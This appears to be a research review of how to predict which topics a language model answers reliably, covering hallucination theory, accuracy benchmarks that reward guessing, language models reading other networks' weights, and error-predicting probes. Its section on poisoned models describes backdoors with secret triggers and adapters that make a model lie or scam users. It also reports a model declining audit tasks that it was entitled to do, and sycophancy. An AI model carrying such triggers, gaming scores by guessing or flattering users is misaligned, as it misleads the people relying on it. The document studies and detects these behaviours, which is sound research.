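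S is also only a proxy, because Smith and colleagues had no access to any model's training data. A count of publications reflects both how much attention a topic gets and how many separate facts it contains. A topic with a million papers gets more attention than one with a thousand, but many of the extra papers will add new facts to remember instead of repeating old ones.

The test was easier than ordinary questions in one respect, because the models could choose which references to list and would tend to pick famous ones. A model has no such choice when a lawyer asks about a particular judgment. The prompt also called for a list without commentary, so the scores measure recall and are little evidence of whether a model would abstain. All the topics were in English, and nobody knows whether the same coefficients would hold for drug doses or tax rates.

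### Facts that appear only once

Even with unlimited storage and no mistakes in its training data, a base model would still make some errors. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, linked the minimum error rate to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to questions and abstentions. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026.

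Suppose, for example, the training data contain a billion statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 800 million are about people whose birthdays appear more than once, and the other 200 million are about people whose birthdays appear only once.

1. Remove any one statement and check whether the remaining text contains the same fact. For the 20% of statements that appear once, it doesn't. A new statement from the same source will therefore concern an unfamiliar person about 20% of the time. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.
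2. Pretraining pushes the model to match the frequencies in its text. A model that does so is calibrated, like a weather forecaster who is right to predict a 30% chance of rain because it rains on 30% of such days. If about 20% of birthday statements concern people outside the training data, a calibrated model will put about 20% of its probability on such statements.
3. Nothing in the training data indicates the right date for those people. Each has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so almost all of that probability falls on wrong dates.
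4. The model therefore gets about 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%, of its birthday statements wrong.

The theorem in Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, adds corrections for chance and for imperfect calibration. With a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here, s is the share of training statements whose fact appears once, w is the number of wrong answers to each question, N is the number of training statements, and δ measures miscalibration. In the birthday example, the minimum is 20% − 0.55% − 0.50% − δ, or about 18.9% − δ. If δ were 5 points, the minimum would fall to 13.9%. With only 1,000 training statements, the third term would exceed 200%, so the theorem would guarantee nothing.

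The 20% is a share of statements, not of people, so people who appear once could be a large majority of everyone in the text. The errors in this argument concern people the model has never encountered, and those who appear once serve only to estimate how many others are missing from the text. The error rate is the share of all responses that are wrong, so it isn't the hallucination rate that AA-Omniscience reports.

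Kalai and Vempala show that the result holds for each type of fact separately, so it can be applied to individual topics. Suppose that 5% of the statements about one subject and 40% of those about another contain facts that appear only once in the training data. If the model is well calibrated on both, its minimum error rates will be about 5% and 40%. Country capitals appear so often that the theorem sets no minimum for them, and models rarely get them wrong. Obituaries and the minutes of town meetings contain many facts that appear nowhere else.

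Kalai and colleagues derive the bound by comparing how well a model writes true statements with how well it judges whether statements are true. In the judging test, half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods, and a statement counts as accepted if the model gives it more than a threshold probability. The model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate on this test, minus corrections for calibration and for the number of valid answers. The factor of two appears because only half the test statements are true.

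Models also make errors that have nothing to do with rare facts. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Models process tokens instead of letters, which makes letters harder to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out and got the right answer. Some unreliability comes from a mismatch between the model and the task, and counting how often facts appear in the training data would not predict it.

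### Objections to the bound

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The facts must be arbitrary, so that knowing some of them does not help predict the others. False answers must greatly outnumber true ones. The training data must consist of independent draws from a fixed source and contain no errors. Real text violates all of these assumptions to some degree. A drug's name may suggest its class, and a model that learns such patterns can answer some questions correctly without having seen the answer. But errors in the training data make mistakes more likely.

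Kalai and Vempala's framework also has a weak definition of a fact. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, note that it treats any statement the source can produce as a "fact". If the source is Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain counts as a hallucination, and a mistake in Wikipedia counts as a fact.

Kalai and Vempala deny that every language model has to make things up, although the word "must" in their title has led people to think so. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer questions using a database and a calculator, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never state a falsehood. The bound wouldn't apply to this program because it would be badly calibrated as a predictor of text.

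Das and Srivastava proved, under similar assumptions, that even an uncalibrated model will very likely give some probability to false statements if it gives any to statements outside its training data. More training data alone doesn't remove the problem as long as the model keeps producing new statements.

Scholarly references fit the theory least well. Most papers appear in several places, such as the author's website, a publication index and other papers' bibliographies. Few references should therefore appear only once in the training data, so the theorem implies few unavoidable errors, yet inventing references is one of language models' best-known failures. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one explanation. This fits the results of Smith and colleagues, who found that larger models recalled references better. A model can thus be unreliable on a topic either because the facts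 were missing from its training data or because it failed to retain them.

### Why models guess

A base model imitates text in which people usually state a date and seldom write that they don't know it. Post-training can change this by rewarding the model for saying it doesn't know, but developers often score models in ways that reward guessing.

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that guesses someone's birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so guessing has a higher expected score than answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave little. They argue that these scores influence every stage of development, including which training data to use and which model to release.

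OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two columns are calculated from the first three.

| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 33% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 99% | −51 |

A leaderboard based on accuracy would put o4-mini first, by two points, even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

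Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce errors in four models from different companies. Each model answered a question twice, compared the two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. On 4,326 SimpleQA questions, this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14% but also lowered its accuracy from 49% to 42%. Wrong answers and accuracy also fell for the other three models. A developer who judged the method by accuracy would therefore reject it, even though it improves the net score.

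As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. When they did this, the models abstained more as the penalty for errors rose, but not enough. With a penalty of three or nine points for each wrong answer, all four models scored below zero without the double check, so they would have done better by abstaining every time.

This experiment shows that accuracy scores discourage a useful method, but not how much such scores have shaped any released model, because developers rarely reveal how they weigh different tests. The higher net scores of 2026 models on AA-Omniscience suggest that developers can resist the incentive.

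One could instead change pretraining to penalise "I don't know" less. Santosh Vempala told IBM Think that this might have undesirable side effects, because nobody fully understands why the current method works so well.

A model's tendency to guess can widen the gap in wrong answers between topics. Suppose a model can recall 90% of the answers in pharmacology and 40% in medieval history. If it guesses on four-fifths of the remaining questions and every guess is wrong, it will give wrong answers to 8% of the pharmacology questions and 48% of the history ones. If post-training reduces guessing to one-fifth, the figures fall to 2% and 12%. The model recalls as much as before, but the gap in wrong answers shrinks from 40 points to 10.

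### Counting facts in the training data

A forecaster predicting reliability by topic would want to know how often each fact in the topic appears in the training data. Counting documents about the topic isn't enough, because a thousand articles may repeat the same ten facts or contain a thousand different ones. The count would also have to include rewordings of each fact. Most open-weight releases don't include the training data, which is why Smith and colleagues had to rely on OpenAlex. With fully open releases such as Olmo 3, a forecaster could count the facts directly, but would have to search trillions of tokens.

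Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, built their own training data so that they would know how often each fact appeared. Their first models were bigrams, simple programs that predict each item from the one before it. Each fact listed an actor, a co-star, a film, and the film's director, genre and year, all drawn from the film database IMDb. A model trained on 10,000 statements and then generated 10,000 of its own.

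Miao and Kearns varied the share of facts that appeared only once by changing how often facts repeated. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose nearly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The increase was half as steep as the share of once-seen facts alone would suggest, because the theorem subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. They also fine-tuned language models on short biographies and again found more false statements when more facts appeared only once.

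Counts of distinct facts can be misleading. In one study, repeating as little as 5% of the training examples reduced false statements by up to 40%, even though the share of facts seen only once stayed the same. The effect was statistically significant in six of eight set-ups. Developers often remove duplicates from their data and train on some sources more than once, so a forecaster would need to know what the model actually processed and in what proportions.

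Even complete counts would not give a formula that works for every model. Miao and Kearns tried to turn the theorem into an equation with fixed coefficients, but the coefficients varied considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data. Someone who had the counts would still have to test the model on a sample of topics to find out how strongly its errors depend on the counts.

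## What can be read from the weights without running the model

Nobody has a method for turning a model's weights into a list of the topics it handles reliably. For an open-weight model, such a method would make it matter much less that outsiders lack the training data and can't count the facts in it, because training produced the weights from that data. In 2026 researchers found that language models, given the raw weights of a small network, can often identify the task it learned. But the game-playing networks in the best-known tests are over a hundred million times smaller than Kimi K3, and identifying a network's task is much easier than judging where its answers are right.

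### Why the weights fix every answer without listing them

Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, points out that a network's weights and architecture fully specify its behaviour on every possible input. For a language model, that behaviour is the probability of every possible next token after any text. These probabilities, the serving settings, such as temperature, and the random numbers that the software draws together determine the model's answer to every question. Anyone who had all of this and an answer key for a topic could work out how reliable the model is on that topic.

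The obvious way to find a model's weak topics is to test it by running it on questions. A method that uses only the weights would have to be a shortcut for finding inputs that lead to wrong outputs, and there may be no shortcut that works for every network. Suppose a network takes a completed Sudoku grid and outputs 1 if the grid solves a certain puzzle. Its weights determine which grid that is, but finding it means solving the puzzle, and nobody knows a fast general method for very large puzzles of this kind. *Naturally learned behaviors in deep MLPs resist detection*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites worst-case results of this type for neural networks in general, but notes that a general algorithm may be unnecessary in practice because ordinary training might produce networks that are easier to analyse.

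### Why a fact has no labelled place

The labels in a weights file name parts of the calculation, such as an attention matrix in layer 40, not topics such as pharmacology. Because a model's concepts overlap, a weight that helps recall the capital of Australia also affects many unrelated answers. t3n's *OpenAI öffnet die Black Box*, a German article, adds that even a simple concept may be split between neurons in different parts of a network.

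The weights also have no standard location for a topic such as Swiss inheritance law, so a map of one model would not carry over to another. The units in a hidden layer, one between the input and the output, can swap places without affecting the results, as long as their incoming and outgoing weights move with them. A layer of 64 units has 64! possible orders, or about 10^89, and all of them compute the same function. In networks that apply the function tanh to each unit, flipping the sign of every weight into and out of a unit also changes nothing, because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, reordered the units of two small networks and flipped the signs for half of them, which altered every weight. GPT-6 Astra described the same relationships before and after, so a capable reader can cope with these changes in a tiny network.

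Even a complete inventory of what a model has stored would not show which topics it is right about. Suppose the inventory shows that the model links a drug to a maximum daily dose of 40 mg. If that matches current medical guidance but a regulator lowers the limit to 20 mg next month, the model's answer becomes wrong even though its weights have not changed. A popular misconception can also leave as strong a trace in the weights as a fact, because pretraining trains the model to predict text whether or not the text is true. Someone with a trusted reference could check the inventory against it, but they could also simply ask the model questions and check its answers.

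### Language models that read weights

Rikiya Takehi, a PhD student at MIT, and several collaborators published a blog post on 2 November 2026 about giving GPT-6 Astra the weights of other networks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*. They use the term "weight-space programming" for reading weights, repairing them and writing new ones. Kundu (2026) reports in *Same Fix, Different Weights* that they printed the weights as rows of numbers, one row for each input unit, and asked GPT-6 Astra in plain language what the network had learned to do.

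Astra named the game that each of four game-playing networks played (Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway) without tools or a list of candidates. It also identified which of three image generators drew circles, which drew squares and which drew triangles. In another test, Takehi and colleagues took three small language models that predict text one character at a time, removed the layers that link them to actual characters, and let Astra do calculations in Python. Astra named the training text (Python code, Japanese in Roman letters, or English) in all six attempts. Most tests had one to four attempts.

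*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) repeated the game test at the Alan Turing Institute in London. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game in all 12 trials. When the researchers shuffled the numbers within each matrix, both models did no better than chance. The correct answers therefore depended on the weights, not just on guesses about which games researchers like to use.

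However, most of the information the models needed was in the input layer. Each network sees a 10 × 10 board through separate channels for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles, and the prompt identifies those channels. Every weight in that layer therefore corresponds to a known square and a known kind of object. If no object of that kind ever appears on a square, training never adjusts the corresponding weights and they stay small. In a simple heatmap of weight sizes, a person can also recognise Breakout's paddle along the bottom row and the corridors of Pac-Man's maze.

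To find out whether Astra could go beyond the layout, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three more games and asked Astra about each game three times. In Whac-A-Mole, Astra found all nine holes and named the game every time, but it thought the player collected moles by stepping on them. The player actually has to whack them with a separate action. In a game where a spaceship shoots at an asteroid falling towards it, Astra described the movement almost exactly but never noticed that the ship was firing the bullets, and it called the game Frogger all three times. It did better once on a shooting game, where it saw that the player never leaves the middle row and inferred that "up" and "down" fire shots.

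Neural networks whose weights a language model wrote directly are far easier to read than trained ones. Astra wrote a Breakout network in which only 815 of the 20,486 weights were nonzero. Claude and Astra each translated the network into Python without running it, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. Released language models come from ordinary training, which makes nearly every weight nonzero and does not produce such a tidy program.

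### Answers that follow expectations

Kundu tried to separate reading from guessing by training new networks, writing the grading rules in advance and giving Claude Opus 5.5 several attempts at most of the networks. Claude recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained. The Atari networks took the console's 128 bytes of memory as input instead of a board. Claude named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts, but never identified Ms. Pac-Man. It could tell which bytes mattered most to a network, but it relied on published lists it remembered to interpret them in Pong and Breakout.

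When asked what kind of text each model was trained on, Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs, which was right only in the five where the model had learned from English. Claude had estimated how many different characters each model distinguished, about 75–100 for the Python model and 26–38 for the other two. This was a useful clue, because source code uses many more symbols than ordinary prose, but Claude explained it away. In the same 15 runs, it always found the model's main copying head, a component that helps the model repeat earlier text.

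Claude was thus good at finding a mechanism but poor at identifying the training content, which matters most for topic reliability. Elsewhere in the study, Claude again guessed familiar tasks. When Kundu padded networks for four simple control tasks to a common size, Claude named whichever well-known benchmark had that size in 47 of 56 runs. Kundu also trained three image generators to draw circles, squares and triangles, and in 11 of 21 runs Claude answered that they drew handwritten digits.

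Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested more directly whether Claude reads meaning from the weights or supplies it from memory. The networks had about 125,000 weights and classified small pictures. One was trained on CIFAR-10, a famous dataset with ten classes in a standard order. Outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles, and the rest are animals. Claude named the dataset with 90% confidence. Ahmed then renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7, which did not change the network's accuracy.

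After the classes were renumbered, Claude found the group of four at its new positions, but it named the classes from its memory of CIFAR-10's standard order. It misidentified all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted, taking automobile and truck, for example, to be deer and horse. This was a single run, but Claude made similar mistakes with other networks in the study. It mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for a classifier of animal photos, and labelled the network's output for trees "frog".

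Language models should be less prone to this confusion, because an open-weight release normally includes the vocabulary that links each input and output to a token. The layers in between have no such vocabulary. In Ahmed's sessions, Claude also reported reading the first and last layers closely and only sampling the middle ones, though Ahmed did not test directly whether Claude could follow a calculation all the way through.

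### Poisoned and sycophantic models

Some of the tests used small language models. Goworek and colleagues trained models with 190 million parameters and poisoned some of them so that a secret keyword would make them produce gibberish. They gave Astra the weights of a clean model and a poisoned one as text files, told it that one was poisoned, and let it read the files but not run any code. They also tested adapters, which are small sets of added weights that change a model's behaviour. The malicious adapters made the model lie or try to scam the user.

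| What Astra had to tell apart | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| A clean model and one poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 |
| A clean model and one poisoned by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 |
| A harmless adapter and a malicious one | 23 of 32 |
| A harmless adapter and one with a hidden trigger | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32, at two reasoning settings |

Guessing would be right half the time. It would get at least 7 of 10 choices right about 17% of the time, so that result is weak evidence. It would get at least 23 of 32 right only about 1% of the time. Even when Astra chose correctly, it never identified a trigger or described the harmful behaviour in these tests.

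In the easiest test, Astra found a few rare tokens whose input weights training had clearly adjusted in the poisoned model but not in the clean one, and concluded that these tokens were the trigger. They probably came from the gibberish, which the researchers had drawn from the whole vocabulary. A language model's input layer can therefore show that certain tokens appeared in training, but this is far from showing which facts the model learned. Astra also had a clean model for comparison and knew that one of the two was poisoned. Someone who downloads a single model for tax questions has no version with perfect knowledge of tax to compare it with.

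Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, affects factual reliability because a sycophantic model is wrong whenever it adopts a user's mistake. Takehi and colleagues asked Astra which of two versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, was sycophantic. Astra failed in all four attempts when it had only the weights. Kundu trained three similar pairs, and Claude Opus 5.5 chose correctly in all six attempts.

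The results don't establish that Claude is better at this than Astra. Kundu gave Claude the vocabulary and the layer that links tokens to vectors, which let it calculate which components copied answer labels such as "A" or "3". The MIT post does not make clear whether Astra had them. Half of Kundu's questions also used such labels, which made the copying unusually easy to find. Claude's six successes are weaker evidence than they appear, because it made two attempts on each of three pairs and gave much the same answer both times. Guessing would get all three pairs right one time in eight, but would get six independent attempts right only one time in 64. When the researchers let the models see attention patterns, which come from running the network, both Astra and Claude identified the sycophant in every pair.

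### How many tokens a large model would take

Reading weights as text soon becomes impractical. Kundu measured the token length of a network with 13,586 weights in several text formats. The weights took about 35,800 tokens as whole numbers of thousandths, or 2.6 per weight, and 4.6 per weight with three decimal places. Rounding more coarsely hardly helped, because even a short number takes at least one token plus a separator.

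At 2.6 tokens per weight, a million-token prompt holds about 380,000 weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so writing them all out would take more than 7 trillion tokens, which is more than the larger Olmo 3 model processed in its main pretraining run. At $4 per million tokens, the price Kundu paid for Claude's input, giving a model all of those tokens once would cost nearly $30 million.

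Splitting the job into millions of prompts would not solve the problem, because a fact may depend on weights in many layers that would never appear in the same prompt. The limit already affects quite small models. The two files in the Turing Institute's poisoning test would come to about a billion tokens. Qwen3.8-27B, another model that attempted the test, had read only around 10 million of them, about 1%, when it ran out of turns.

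Even when a network's weights fit in a prompt, a language model may be unable to work out what the network computes. Liu and Yang planted a relationship between patients' laboratory values and their risk of death in small medical networks, then asked Astra to describe what each network computed. Without tools, Astra recovered the relationship in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights. On networks with 3,457 weights, it still found a simple threshold in all three runs, but it found an interaction between two laboratory values in only one of three. These larger networks fitted easily into a prompt, but Astra wrote that it could not carry out the calculations it had planned and had used a rough approximation around one typical patient instead.

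### Computing on the weights instead

Models with coding tools avoid the token limit because a program can multiply two matrices without printing them. When Liu and Yang gave Astra a calculator, it found the planted relationship in all 39 runs, on networks with up to 38,401 weights. It raised no false alarms in 21 other runs on networks with nothing planted.

In 27 of the 39 successful runs, the calculator held the network's weights. In the other 12, it only returned the network's predictions, and Astra did just as well. For these networks, asking many well-chosen questions was as informative as having the weights. But they had at most 20 inputs, so a program could explore them thoroughly, whereas nobody can explore every question about tax law.

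Liu and Yang also trained a network on records that left out many deaths among women farmers over 65. With the calculator, Astra found the affected group in all six runs because the group's predicted risk departed from the pattern for other patients. The weights could not show whether the records were faulty or these women really did face a lower risk. Without tools and with a minimal instruction, Astra had declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks, often saying that the prompt gave no reference to judge the network against. It stopped refusing when a fuller instruction told it to choose a sensible reference and continue.

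*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested calculation on a larger scale, with 42 tasks on models of between 2,000 and 7 billion parameters. In the ten reading tasks, the AI systems being tested could analyse a model's weights with code but not run the model. These tasks included finding copying heads and comparing weights from before and after fine-tuning to work out which concept the fine-tuning had taught. GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.928 out of 1 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.744. The benchmark scrambles the weights without changing what the model computes, to prevent the systems from relying on remembered positions.

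The WeightBench tasks closest to topic reliability ask whether a network lacks a skill or has the skill but something blocks it. Three Claude models scored about 0.5, which is what guessing would give, and GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.26. (The benchmark gives zero to any run that breaks its rules or looks as if it might have, so some scores may be too low.)

In Kundu's work on Qwen3.5-0.8B, the model scored only 6.7% on MATH-500, a mathematics test. The score was a poor measure of how much mathematics the model knew, because 93% of its answers ran into the length limit, most of them repeating the same phrases, and every answer it finished was correct. To raise the score, Claude first needed to see the model attempt practice problems, which revealed the repetition at once. Claude then edited a tiny fraction of the weights, and the score rose to 58.1%. About a third of the gain came from a change equivalent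 to raising the temperature.

### The case for better weight readers

Progress has been fast. In the Turing Institute's tests, Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, got 28 of 29 networks right. Among open-weight models, Kimi K3 named the game in 6 of 12 trials and its successor K3.1-Pro in 11 of 12. Goworek and colleagues suspect that the ability is a side effect of training models to write code. If so, it may keep improving without anyone aiming for it. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that the ability probably came from training on people's earlier experiments, and that a full understanding of the leading models is still far off.

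Specialised methods for reading weights may do better than general-purpose ones. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, review research that treats weights as data. In one such study, Unterthiner and colleagues (2020) predicted the accuracy of small networks from statistics of their weights, accounting for at least 98% of the variation. This comes close to what a user would want, but the method predicts a network's accuracy on a whole test, not on each topic within it. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, caution that nobody has verified such results for large language models.

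Kabra and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to read the weights of networks with about 2,000 parameters. It processes each row of weights as a vector instead of as printed digits. With ordinary code handling some steps, it predicted the output of unseen networks with 99% accuracy. They then trained a version to answer questions about unusual features in a network's weights, using about 4,400 networks with harmless faults and no examples of backdoors. They tested it on networks with hidden backdoors. Given one backdoored network and one clean one, it would rate the backdoored one as more suspicious 93% of the time for the standard type of attack and 81% of the time across four types. But at the setting that caught 94% of the standard backdoors, it also flagged 20% of the clean networks. Kabra and colleagues name scaling up to realistic models as the main unsolved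 problem.

Interpreting the difference between two versions of a model already works on much larger models. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned thousands of copies of a model, each to bring up a different topic when the user entered a secret code. They then trained an adapter that makes such a copy name its hidden topic. On copies not used in training the adapter, the answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic, compared with 1.38 for a method that asked the copy 20 ordinary questions. The adapter works by running the altered model, so this isn't strictly reading weights, but it doesn't need the secret code. A second adapter recovered the headline behind a set of invented news stories, but each adapter was nearly useless at the other's task.

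Training a reader to predict topic reliability from weights would require many language models, each with known scores on many topics. Goel and colleagues could make 4,660 training examples with relatively little compute because each was a small change to the same base model, with a hidden topic they had chosen. Pretraining thousands of separate models would take vastly more compute, since pretraining just one can occupy a large cluster for weeks. Fine-tuning copies of one model would take far less, but a reader trained on those copies would probably learn to recognise what fine-tuning had changed, and most of a model's factual knowledge comes from pretraining.

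## What a model's internal activity predicts before it answers

Anyone who has downloaded a model can run it on questions with known answers, record its activations, and use them to train a predictor of its errors. Unlike learning to read weights, this takes only one model. Researchers can use such predictors to tell moderately well which questions a model will get wrong, often before it has produced a word. The predictions are much less reliable for kinds of questions that were missing from the predictor's training examples.

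### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict something from a model's activations. *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (Gottesman and Geva, 2024) introduced an early probe called KEEN. Given only the name of a person, place or other entity, KEEN estimates what share of questions about it a model will answer correctly.

1. Put the name into the phrase "This document describes [name]" and run the model on it once.
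2. Record the activations at the last token of the name. Each layer gives one vector, known as a hidden state.
3. Keep the vectors from three consecutive layers about three-quarters of the way through the model. Earlier research had found that a model's facts about a named thing are easiest to extract around there.
4. Rescale every number to lie between 0 and 1 and average the three vectors into one, z.
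5. Calculate σ(θ · z). This means multiplying each number in z by a weight belonging to the probe, adding up the results, and applying the sigmoid curve, σ, to the total.
6. Adjust the probe's weights, θ, until its estimates are as close as possible to the accuracy that the model actually achieved on questions about each name.

The last step requires real test results. Gottesman and Geva used 3,472 names and wrote about five questions for each, such as where Napoleon was born. They kept a fifth of the names out of training to test the probe.

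KEEN's estimates had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with measured accuracy, depending on the model. A name's popularity, measured by views of its Wikipedia page, had a correlation of at most 0.32. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line prediction accounts for, which is 34–46% for KEEN and no more than about 10% for popularity. The hidden states therefore contain far more information about accuracy than page views do, but most of the variation between names remains unexplained. Some of it is noise, because each name was tested with only five questions. A model whose true accuracy is 60% will score 40% or 80% on such a test about half the time.

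KEEN's advantage over popularity was smaller for the model Vicuna 13B on a second task, predicting how many claims in a generated biography would be true. KEEN's correlation was 0.66, compared with 0.65 for popularity measured on a logarithmic scale.

The six models in the main test were small and are now old. They ranged from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to models with 13 billion parameters from 2023. Kimi K3 is more than 200 times larger than any of them.

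KEEN scores individual names, so an estimate for a whole topic would be an average over many names. Averaging cancels errors that vary randomly from name to name, but not errors that all the names share. If a probe rates Polish athletes 20 points too high on average, the average score for a thousand of them will still be 20 points too high. Estimating reliability on a topic therefore depends heavily on whether the probe stays accurate when the subject changes.

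### Predicting errors on individual questions

Later probes predict whether a model will answer a particular question correctly. Researchers usually evaluate them by AUROC, which is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random question the model gets right than to a random question it gets wrong. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the hidden state at the end of each question, before the model had generated anything. They averaged the hidden states for questions the model went on to answer correctly, did the same for the other questions, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in activation space, and a probe scores a new question by the position of its hidden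 state along that direction. They trained the probes only on TriviaQA, a large set of general trivia questions.

| Test questions | AUROC, lowest and highest of six models |
|---|---|
| General trivia | 0.73–0.83 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 |
| A notable person's year of birth | 0.68–0.83 |
| Which country won an Olympic gold medal | 0.59–0.77 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.50–0.60 |

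For comparison, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained classifiers on only the text of the question. These beat the probe on general trivia for five of the six models, so much of what makes a trivia question hard for a model is apparent from its wording. The probe did better for all six models on questions about cities and birth years. The activations were most useful when the questions differed from the training set.

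A single answer is a poor training label because a model's answers to the same question vary. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (Miftakhova and Zaytsev, 2026) sampled ten answers to each question and trained probes to predict the share that were wrong. The probes also learned which words in the question to weight most heavily. Their AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.86 across five models with up to 9 billion parameters and three sets of questions.

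The probes scored lowest with Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Question length alone was a slightly better predictor there. Miftakhova and Zaytsev trained a separate probe for each model and question set, so their scores measure how well a probe works on the model and type of questions it was trained on.

Another option is to predict correctness after the model has started reasoning. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this on a looped model, which passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly. It used the first 48 tokens of reasoning in cases where no answer had yet appeared. A probe on the hidden states predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features of the text. However, the hidden states had no clear advantage over a language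 model fine-tuned to judge the same visible text.

Suppose a model answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly, and a probe predicts which answers are right with an AUROC of 0.8. Assume too that the probe's scores for right and wrong answers form bell curves of equal width. A threshold that blocks 14 of the 70 right answers will also block about 19 of the 30 wrong ones. The model then answers 67 questions, 84% of them correctly, and its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) rises from 40 to 45. This is a useful improvement, but 11 of the remaining answers are still wrong.

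### Familiar names and wrong answers

A probe can detect very accurately whether a model has encountered a name before and still predict its answers poorly. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters on the names of athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each category had 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure names and 42 invented names.

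Before the models produced any answer, a probe separated the famous names from the invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.99. Simpler measures of how concentrated the activations were separated famous names from obscure real ones almost as well. A probe trained on one category and tested on another still had an average AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, depending on the model.

The models' answers were far worse. Brzezinka had each model describe each of the 42 famous athletes five times, and a strict automated judge checked the answers. The smallest model got all five descriptions right for none of the athletes, and the largest did so for 19. A more lenient judge, which accepted omissions and answers cut off by the length limit, raised these figures to 6 and 33. Small models often identified the athlete correctly but then invented achievements, such as a world championship title for the footballer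 Robert Lewandowski.

Predicting which answers about famous athletes would be correct was much harder than recognising the names. The best probe reached 0.93 on the largest model, but results varied so much between models and scoring rules that Brzezinka considers this figure only suggestive. The models also hardly used the familiarity signal. In 2,520 answers about mostly obscure or invented athletes, they refused twice and hedged once.

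A model's familiarity with a name could still partly make up for not having its training data. According to *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026), a simple probe can predict whether a name occurred in a model's pretraining text, scoring above 90% for models with more than 2 billion parameters. Someone with an open-weight model could use such a probe to look for names that the training text probably lacked. But even when a name did occur, the text may have included only one fact about it, or many facts that the model failed to retain.

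### Topics the probe was not trained on

Probes generalize best when only the wording of the prompt changes. In *HACK* (2025), Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues put trivia questions to models in four settings: instructions to be truthful, an imitation of a hesitant user, a story about two students sitting a test, and realistic requests for help. They trained probes to separate correct answers from errors on facts the model could otherwise recall. On Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained in one setting and tested in another performed within 5% of a probe trained in the test setting.

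All of those questions came from the same trivia collection, and the probes used activations from the end of the answer. The experiment therefore shows that a probe can still work when the prompt changes, but it doesn't test a change of topic. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues came closer to testing this, because their probe used activations from before the answer and they varied the subject while keeping the questions short and factual. The probe transferred well to cities and birth years and less well to Olympic medals. It failed on mathematical word problems.

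A detector trained in one language works in another for some models but not others. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) tested six models on 772 questions in English and Arabic, with a detector that used activations recorded while the model was writing its answer. A detector trained in English and tested in Arabic had an AUROC of 0.78 for Phi-4-mini, as good as one trained in Arabic. For Silma, an Arabic-focused model, the AUROC was 0.43, worse than guessing.

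The direction of transfer also mattered. For Aya, another multilingual model, a detector trained on English scored 0.73 in Arabic, but one trained on Arabic scored 0.57 in English. Transfer scores between two sets of Arabic questions ranged from 0.44 to 0.86. Alansari and colleagues conclude that the signals transfer for most models. That is fair on average, but someone with a new model would have to test it to learn whether it was an exception.

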